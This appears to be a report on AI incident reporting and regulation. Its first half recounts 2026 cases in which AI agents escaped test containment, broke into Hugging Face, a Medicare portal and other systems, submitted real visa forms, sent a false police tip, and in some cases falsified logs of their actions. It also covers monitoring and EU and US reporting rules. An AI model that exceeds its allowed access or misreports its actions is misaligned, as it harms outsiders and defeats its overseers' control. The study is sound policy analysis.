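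The incidents look alike but do not all have the same cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that its instructions to the models described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to contain them, and many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Checking the connection before each test could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whereas OpenAI needed stronger containment and someone to act on the warnings. An incident database that filed all these cases under "AI agent enters a real company's systems" would hide that difference unless it also recorded the causes.

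### What was shared, and what was checked

OpenAI reported the software flaws to the company that could fix them, helped Hugging Face with its investigation, and presented early findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Its technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation then gave other developers a detailed account of how the agents had behaved. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to make this much detail public. The exact instructions and some details of the main model's training remain private, which makes it harder for other developers to test whether their own models would do the same. OpenAI has also not published the results of its continuing review of how staff handled the early warnings.

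OpenAI checked some of its changes. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the incident. Models faced the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and had a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards turned off, tried to break in during 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never tried.

This difference is large, but it is less relevant to the July attack than it seems. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and OpenAI gives no result for the research model behind most of the rest. The test also measures whether a model attempts a break-in, while much of the damage in July came from agents recruiting and helping one another. OpenAI reports no attempts by Astra but does not say how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that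 rate, about 300 of every 10,000 agents would attempt a break-in, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

OpenAI also ran its monitoring programs on records of the attack. It concluded that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By then, the company had used its findings from the investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on these records. A stronger check would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not studied, such as those at Anthropic, Meta and Google, if those companies were willing to share the transcripts.

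## What must developers report to governments, and do the rules cover what has happened?

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, but it also sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to send that report. Similar doubts apply to most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. Lawmakers wrote the reporting duties mainly for deaths, injuries and very large losses, while the AI agents that escaped their tests that summer mostly broke into computers and filled in online forms.

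The duties are also new. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Australia has so far only proposed a reporting duty. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

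### Who must report what

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? | What the recipient must do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | No | No set step |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Only as supporting data | No set step |
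| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | No | Take appropriate measures within 7 days and notify the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority for the 24-hour reports | One kind of event before harm | Review the reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary |
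| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | One kind of event before harm | In New York, publish an annual report |

These rules rest on two definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues set side by side. In the EU, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

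- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's critical safety incident covers different ground:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
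- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of New York's law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopted California's wording. Under SB 53, only the clause on deception can require a report before anyone is harmed.

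These laws would probably not require anyone to report the pharmacy customer's case. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, so California's definition does not apply. Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot counted as high-risk, which a shop's customer-service tool usually does not. Article 55 comes closest, because a hospital stay for bleeding is probably serious harm to health and an indirect link is enough. But that duty would fall on the model's developer, which would learn of the bleeding only if the pharmacy passed on the complaint.

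The Code of Practice adds details that Article 55 leaves out. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the Code by the law firm act legal, a company sends an initial report with what it knows and records what is missing. It later adds any failure of its safeguards and any patterns in its monitoring data that may be connected to the incident. These patterns can include earlier near misses, so the AI Office learns of a near miss only after something worse has happened.

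Article 73 has an uncertain start date. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* gives August 2026, but the EU then amended the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment appears not to have changed that chapter's start date. Read literally, Article 73 already applies, but it has little practical effect until the rules that identify high-risk systems also apply.

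Once the reporting duty takes effect, companies that fail to report could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. Under the draft, even a sharp drop in accuracy or a period of downtime can count as a malfunction, according to Hunton. But a company doesn't have to report a malfunction until it leads to one of the listed harms, so authorities will get these warnings only after harm has occurred.

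All these rules cover how companies must send reports in more detail than what governments must do with them. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 explicitly requires the authority that receives a report to tell other developers about a fault that their systems might share.

### Did OpenAI owe a report about Hugging Face?

OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the attack by late August. Hennis doubts that the law required OpenAI to do so (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Herbosch concludes that it did, but warns that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

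Much of the dispute is about harm. The attack killed nobody and disabled no critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private code, but it is debatable whether that is serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover it. The Commission's guidelines, however, include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious breach. But the guidelines are not binding and the Code is voluntary, so a court could still read the Act more narrowly.

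Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a loophole, because the models that escaped were still in internal testing. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the case for exempting it looks strong.

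The Commission's guidelines offer a way around it, because they treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, as the same model, both before and after release. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a product on sale in Europe, the duty could apply. OpenAI has kept some details of the model's training private, so outsiders cannot check whether it did. The AI Office could also point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a few of the agents, if that model was available in the EU at the time.

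If the exemption holds, a developer that never put its model on the market would not have to report to the AI Office, even if the model repeatedly attacked outsiders.

OpenAI appears to read the duty narrowly. In May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers, who made this public in September, said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. It had also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had turned into a makeshift message board. Euractiv's headline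 presents the missing RubyGems report as a breach of EU rules, although the article acknowledges that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

OpenAI's position is stronger in California. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. The first half of that clause fits, because some agents had falsified the records of their actions in a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The second half requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and small experiments in altering a log may not do so. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

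The public may not find out whether California's officials agree. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and the annual summaries, which start in 2027, will leave out companies' names.

### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It has used them to send requests for information. A company must answer these requests, but receiving one does not mean that it has broken the law. Some outlets have called the requests an investigation, though that term seems to be the journalists' own.

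Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first requests in late August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. Huxiu reported that more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had received requests, but noted that the Commission had not published a full list.

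Virkkunen gave more detail in two October speeches, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 14 October she listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. She again named no company.

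The link to particular incidents comes from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on the day of the second speech. According to Constantin's summary of it, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI about Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Euronews says the EU "is investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta later wrote that the Office had opened an investigation. Constantin's headline uses the same word, but the article adds that The Next Web had not verified the report.

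In the quoted remarks, Virkkunen mentions only requests for information. It is also unclear from the remarks whether OpenAI and Anthropic received a separate set of requests in October or whether Euronews had identified two recipients of the August requests. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

The requests could produce useful information even if the companies were never required to file an incident report. Article 55 also requires these companies to assess and limit the danger their models pose, so the AI Office can ask how a company contains its agents without first proving that a particular break-in was a serious incident. The research exemption could still hinder such requests, because the same definition of a model limits all these duties.

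### The Medicare portal and the visa applications

Another of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in to tell the Australian government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox.

None of the duties in the table clearly required OpenAI to report the intrusion. It caused no known injury, and access to a statistics portal falls well short of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a duty had applied, a month's delay would have been about twice California's normal limit and ten times New York's. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. The Code of Practice addresses this problem by calling for an early report that is open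 about its gaps.

The visa applications submitted during Anthropic's tests caused even less damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The tests produced 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

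Anthropic itself told the government about the applications and disclosed them publicly in October. None of the laws seems to have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model was not trying to deceive the company. But the incident shows that a model may continue a task in the real world when its practice environment breaks. The consequences would have been more serious if the form had authorised a payment or cancelled someone's benefits.

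### Three clocks

Anthropic's October disclosure also covered a false homicide tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Again, no law in the table clearly required a report, although a false tip could have led officers to question or arrest an innocent person.

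Hoefer uses this incident to distinguish between when an incident occurs, when the company detects it, and when the company notifies someone. Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before detection, while reporting laws mostly limit the time between detection and notification. If Anthropic detected the tip on 28 September and the reporting laws had covered it, California's 15-day limit would have expired on 13 October and a 72-hour limit on 1 October. Under either limit, the company could have told the police within days of finding the tip and met its deadline, even though more than two months had passed since the model sent it.

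A deadline that starts at detection also favours companies that monitor their systems less closely. A developer that reviews its agents' actions daily has to start reporting sooner than one that checks its logs every three months, even if their agents do the same thing on the same day. Starting the deadline when the event occurs would remove that advantage, but it would punish companies for events they could not reasonably have detected. Regulators could instead require a minimum standard of monitoring alongside the reporting deadline, which is why the AI Office's questions about monitoring are relevant.

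In the other incidents, the delays came at different points. OpenAI took about a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, but contacted Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, the long delay came after detection, and a firm deadline would have helped.

It also matters whom the company notifies. After Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, according to Fischer and Presta. A company could warn its victims immediately without telling regulators or other developers, or do the reverse.

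### What the US government has asked for

The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure within days. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

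In early November, Hoefer could say who was in charge of the process but not how it would work. The word "immediately" also leaves open which reporting deadline applies. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta concluded that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. The task force's "must" was therefore a political demand at that point, though companies hoping for good relations with the White House had reason to take it seriously.

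The day after that first meeting made the news, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published more detailed advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" breach limits that the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. These limits can be implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An agent following commands that a hacker hid in a web page is therefore an attack on the agent and not primarily a control incident.

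The Hugging Face attack was both a cybersecurity incident, which is defined by what happens to a computer system or its data, and a control incident, which is defined by what the agent does. An agent that made an unauthorised payment through a secure banking website would cause only a control incident.

The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer writes that the guidance gives companies channels to share information about both kinds of event with all three agencies. The final stage of the guidance covers contacting the people affected, notifying the government and informing the public. Companies should also set up a way for outsiders to report problems to them.

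These federal definitions fit the events of 2026 much better than the state laws do. The visa applications look like a control incident, because the model left the practice environment that marked the limits of its task. So does the false police tip, if nobody instructed the model to send it. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May and the outage of 5 July would probably both count under the federal definition, and a report about either could have reached the government before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Neither event would clearly count under California's definition.

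OpenAI could still have chosen not to report. The document with the broadest definition has the least legal force, and the agencies may mostly hear from companies already inclined to be open. But a voluntary system can collect information about near misses that a company would hesitate to give a regulator that could fine it.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, the known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and better reporting rules would help only if companies could find the rest. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because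 there is too much data for people to read.

The guidance warns companies not to rely on AI monitors alone. It also asks senior executives to be more directly involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a test, after hearing about the risks. At OpenAI on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

Under the guidance, a control incident must involve "significant" actions, but the agencies ask each company to write its own criteria for now and list a common system of severity scores as future work. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether to report the same behaviour. A rise in reports might therefore mean only that one large developer had lowered its threshold.

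## How do observed harms change laws and regulations?

A government that receives incident reports still has to decide whether to change its rules. Legislators can write regular reviews into a law, or they can wait until a shocking event persuades enough people that the law is inadequate. The EU and California have both written reviews into their AI laws. But public outrage was the main cause of the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs and of the first American laws on companion chatbots.

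### Reviews written into the law

Researchers call this kind of scheduled revision planned adaptation. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for it in American environmental, health and safety rules. A programme qualified only if officials had committed to revising the rules as knowledge improved and were also working to produce that knowledge. Few programmes did both, but air-quality regulation did. US law requires regulators to review the limits on fine particles every five years, and the government paid for research into how harmful the particles were.

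*Adaptive Regulation* (2019), by Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, distinguishes between discretionary and automatic adaptation. In discretionary adaptation, officials look at the evidence and decide what to do. In automatic adaptation, the rule specifies in advance what will change if a measurement crosses a threshold. Officials cannot delay an automatic change, but it requires a measurement that is hard to distort. For example, if a rule tightened whenever incident reports doubled, a surge in press interest could trigger it even if harm had not increased.

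The main reviews in AI law are discretionary:

| Provision | What it covers | Who decides | Used because of incident data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7 | Adding or changing uses on the high-risk list | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No |
| AI Act, Article 112 | A yearly assessment of the high-risk list and the banned practices | The Commission assesses, but only a new law can change the bans | The first assessment came after negotiators had agreed a new ban |
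| California, SB 53 | Yearly recommendations on which models and developers the law covers | The Department of Technology recommends and the legislature decides | No, the first are due by 1 January 2027 |

Article 7 lets the Commission change the high-risk list through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts under powers legislators gave it. Any added use must belong to one of eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and must be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission may have to wait until 2 December 2027 before it can add anything. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives that date as the start of the power, because the article belongs to a part of the Act that legislators postponed in July 2026.

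*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the state collect reports of harm, use them to find gaps in regulators' powers, and create a way to update the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers. SB 53, passed three months later, contains versions of both the reporting and updating ideas but barely connects them. One state office will summarise the incident reports, while the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department's list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so if a year of reports showed that this definition missed most escapes by AI agents, legislators would have to notice the problem themselves.

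### The Commission's first review

The European Commission should have finished its first yearly assessment in August 2025. It missed that deadline and published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* on 20 May 2026.

Its staff started with 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had listed between January 2024 and May 2025. They set aside almost half because the incidents fell outside the AI Act or were already covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Another 10 per cent or so involved products like medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which the Act covers separately. After further exclusions, about 30 per cent remained, or roughly 1,100 incidents. They compared two-thirds of these with the list of bans and one-third with the high-risk list. They mostly avoided giving precise proportions because the monitor's summaries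 were often too short to classify an incident reliably.

The review found one clear gap in the bans, which did not cover apps that make fake nudes. The two closest bans cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits their vulnerabilities, in ways that lead to harmful behaviour, but these apps alter a picture of the victim without influencing the victim's behaviour. The Commission thought existing bans might already cover some AI-assisted scams, and it left those, along with political disinformation and companion chatbots, for further monitoring.

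The incident records ended seven months before the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so evidence of the gap existed before the public outcry. It is less clear whether officials would have acted on it without the scandal, because they published their analysis afterwards. Some respondents to a mid-2025 consultation had already raised the issue of AI-generated nudes. But when the Commission consulted national governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They argued that the rules were too new to know whether they worked.

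That argument could delay changes for a long time. The Commission wants experience with the high-risk rules before it expands the list, but most of those rules will not apply until December 2027 or later. In McCray, Oye and Petersen's terms, the EU has committed to reviewing its rules but has been slow to produce the knowledge needed for the reviews. The EU currently depends largely on a database compiled from news reports for that knowledge.

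### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland explained why a single event can lead to policy change when years of evidence have not. Such an event, which he calls a focusing event, is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, which makes it hard for those who benefit from the existing rules to keep the problem off the agenda.

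American legislators had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989. Congress passed a law on it 17 months later. Birkland found that the effect varies between disasters. Earthquakes led to more organised pressure for new policies than hurricanes did, partly because a community of scientists and engineers was ready to explain what should change. Without such a group, an event may attract only brief attention.

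### From deepfake pornography to the EU ban

The EU's ban took effect almost nine years after the harm behind it first appeared. The table shows the main steps and how information about the harm reached the public or legislators. The information on events from December 2025 to mid-March 2026 comes mostly from The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who brought it to attention |
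|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | The technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was using AI to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos | Journalists |
| June 2019 | Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs | Journalists |
| September 2023 | More than 20 girls in Almendralejo, Spain, learned that AI-generated nudes of them were circulating | Families |
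| Late December 2025 | xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature, and users of the social network X began to undress real women and girls | Victims and other users |
| 5–6 January 2026 | Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images in two days, by one estimate | AI Forensics, a research non-profit |
| 15 January | 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) called for a ban | Legislators |
| 26 January | The Commission opened an investigation into X | A regulator |
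| 11 March | The Commission confirmed that EU law did not ban such AI systems | A regulator |
| 13 March | National governments added a ban to their position on a pending AI bill | Governments |
| 26 March | Parliament backed a ban by 569 votes to 45 | Legislators |
| By 8 May | Parliament and the governments reached a provisional agreement | Negotiators |
| 20 May | The Commission published its review | The OECD's incident monitor |
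| 8 July | Parliament and the Council signed the law | Legislators |
| 2 December | The ban took effect | – |

The incident database came last, after negotiators had agreed on the ban. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported the agreement on 8 May, before the Commission published its review. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions the duty to keep the bans under review, but it justifies the change by the "widespread use" of such tools and does not cite the incident analysis. The Commission's letter of 11 March probably had more influence, because it showed legislators that they could not rely on existing law.

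The Grok case closely fits Birkland's description. Grok's users posted the images on a public network, so officials, journalists and victims saw them within days, and neither X nor xAI could dispute that they existed. The Spanish case was also shocking and happened while legislators were still negotiating the original AI Act, but they settled for a rule requiring people to label deepfakes.

One difference in 2026 was that a suitable bill was already under discussion. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the AI Act, in November 2025. It would delay the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, so supporters of the delay needed the bill to pass quickly. France and Spain championed the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the bill without it. The ban was still not assured, since the MEPs leading the negotiations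 left it out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. If Grok's new feature had appeared a year later, its critics might have had to start with a new bill.

### What the ban covers, and its first day

The EU's ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not offer a system designed to make such material. It also may not offer a general system that people can predictably and repeatedly use to make it, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to stop them. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

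National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban. They can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping the apps off their services. Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

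Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifying websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, and that Green MEPs had commissioned the research.

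The investigators also uploaded a lifelike AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The ban protects identifiable people, and the person in the picture did not exist, so the test does not prove that the sites broke the law. Testing with a real person's photograph could be illegal. Mantzarlis therefore suggests a safe harbour that would let testers use real photographs donated for the purpose.

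The first morning is too early to judge a ban, but these figures provide a baseline. Visits to the ten sites could fall because users had moved to others, so a later check should also look for the images themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) did this for politicians in *Targeted and Ignored*, searching 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. They report that about one in six women MEPs are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Most of these cases are associations, such as a page that advertises a nudifying tool beside an MEP's portrait, or an old search result whose content may be gone or may never have existed. The researchers found manipulated images currently online for eight MEPs, all women, or about 3 per cent of the women in Parliament. Repeating the search in a year would show whether either number had fallen, although old images could stay online even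 if nobody made new ones.

### From teenagers' deaths to companion chatbot laws

The American laws on companion chatbots began with deaths that only the families knew about at first.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide |
| October 2024 | The boy's mother sued Character.AI, and the *New York Times* told his story |
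| January 2025 | State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in California |
| May 2025 | New York passed a law on AI companions as part of its budget |
| September 2025 | California's legislature passed SB 243, federal regulators opened an inquiry, the girl's family sued Character.AI, and parents testified in Congress |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill |
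| 5 November 2025 | New York's law took effect |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 took effect |

Most of the information about the deaths came from families and courts. The boy's mother quoted his conversations with the chatbot in her lawsuit, journalists reported them, and she later campaigned for SB 243. The lawsuit made legislators and the public aware of his death at the same time, but almost eight months after it happened, so the death itself was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The girl had died earlier, but her case did not influence how the bill was drafted because her family did not sue until a few days after the legislature had passed it. No court has established that a chatbot caused either death.

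SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law also requires a procedure for suicidal users, but requires regular reminders for users of all ages.

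Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that this could amount to a total ban for minors. The same deaths and public concern were behind AB 1064 and the bill that became law, so the attention helped to get a law passed but did not determine how strict it would be.

SB 243 does include some follow-up. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They do not have to report how many people used the chatbot, so referrals might rise only because more people were using it. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that legislators had removed a requirement to count how often chatbots themselves brought up suicide. That count would have been a better measure of whether the products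 were becoming safer.

The EU considered similar products through its planned review and reached a different result. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and other respondents raised companion chatbots. The Commission replied that existing bans might cover the most harmful chatbots, that most therapy chatbots did not fit any use on the high-risk list, and that it would collect more evidence. Even if that evidence is alarming, the Commission may be unable to act alone, because emotional support does not obviously belong to any of the list's eight areas. The Commission does not have to review those areas until August 2028.

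### How long did the laws take?

The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock:

| Starting point | Binding rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First press report of AI face-swapped pornography, December 2017 | EU ban | Almost 9 years |
| Report on DeepNude, June 2019 | EU ban | About 7 years and 5 months |
| Grok's image-editing feature, late December 2025 | EU ban | About 11 months |
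| Girl's death in Colorado, November 2023 | New York's law | About 2 years |
| Boy's death in Florida, February 2024 | New York's law | About 20 months |
| Boy's death in Florida, February 2024 | SB 243 | About 22 months |
| Lawsuit over the boy's death, October 2024 | SB 243 | About 14 months |

Both the EU and the American states had binding rules within about 14 months of a case becoming a political issue. That is quick for legislation, but the table includes only harms that led to laws, so it leaves out those whose victims are still waiting for one. In the deepfake case, most of the delay came before the scandal, when the harm was well documented but few legislators treated it as urgent.

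### Does outrage produce good law?

Critics of event-driven legislation argue that it favours harms that make vivid stories and fixes only the most recent failure. The EU's Digital Omnibus provides some support for the first criticism. It banned nudifying tools from December 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, by 16 months. The Commission had proposed the delay before Grok's new feature appeared, so the scandal over that feature did not cause it, but nobody threatened to block the bill to protect people wrongly rejected by credit models.

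The Commission's review, which allows a rough comparison of harms, found many incidents involving sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation, but only the deepfakes led to a new ban. The Commission believed that existing rules dealt with some of the scams and disinformation but not with the deepfakes, so vividness alone doesn't explain the difference.

The complaint that laws only repair the last failure is weaker. The EU's ban goes beyond Grok's image editing on a social network. It also covers video and audio, the specialised apps that had existed since 2019, and any general system with inadequate safeguards. SB 243 is more closely tied to past failures. Its three-hour reminder responds to the long, absorbing conversations described in the lawsuits, and is less strict than the one-hour reminder that Character.AI had announced in 2024. But the law covers every operator of a companion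 chatbot in the state, including those that had never been sued and had introduced no reminders.

Defenders of event-driven law reply that without public attention, there would often be no law at all. The EU's experience supports them. In May 2025 most of the governments consulted saw no reason to change the list of bans, but ten months later their representatives added one. The technology and the evidence of harm had existed throughout, but doing nothing had become politically riskier.

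Attention can therefore lead to a law, but the harms that get attention are not always the ones that most need a law. Planned reviews are better suited to finding those harms, since officials can look for patterns that no single victim would see. The Commission's first review found such patterns. For example, it noted that the high-risk list might not clearly cover AI used to screen tenants or to decide who can get a phone or electricity contract. The Commission proposed collecting more evidence of actual harm before changing the list, but its incident data depended on news reports, which rarely cover people turned down by such systems.

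## Does learning from incidents reduce later harm?

People who defend incident reporting in companies, hospitals or governments usually say that it prevents later harm. For that to be true, people must collect reports, the reports must lead to changes, and the changes must reduce harm. Anyone can count reports or read a rewritten rule, but showing that a change reduced harm requires measuring harm independently of the reports and estimating what would have happened without the change. Few people have tried this for AI, so most of the evidence comes from older industries.

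### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no mechanism for warning other airlines.

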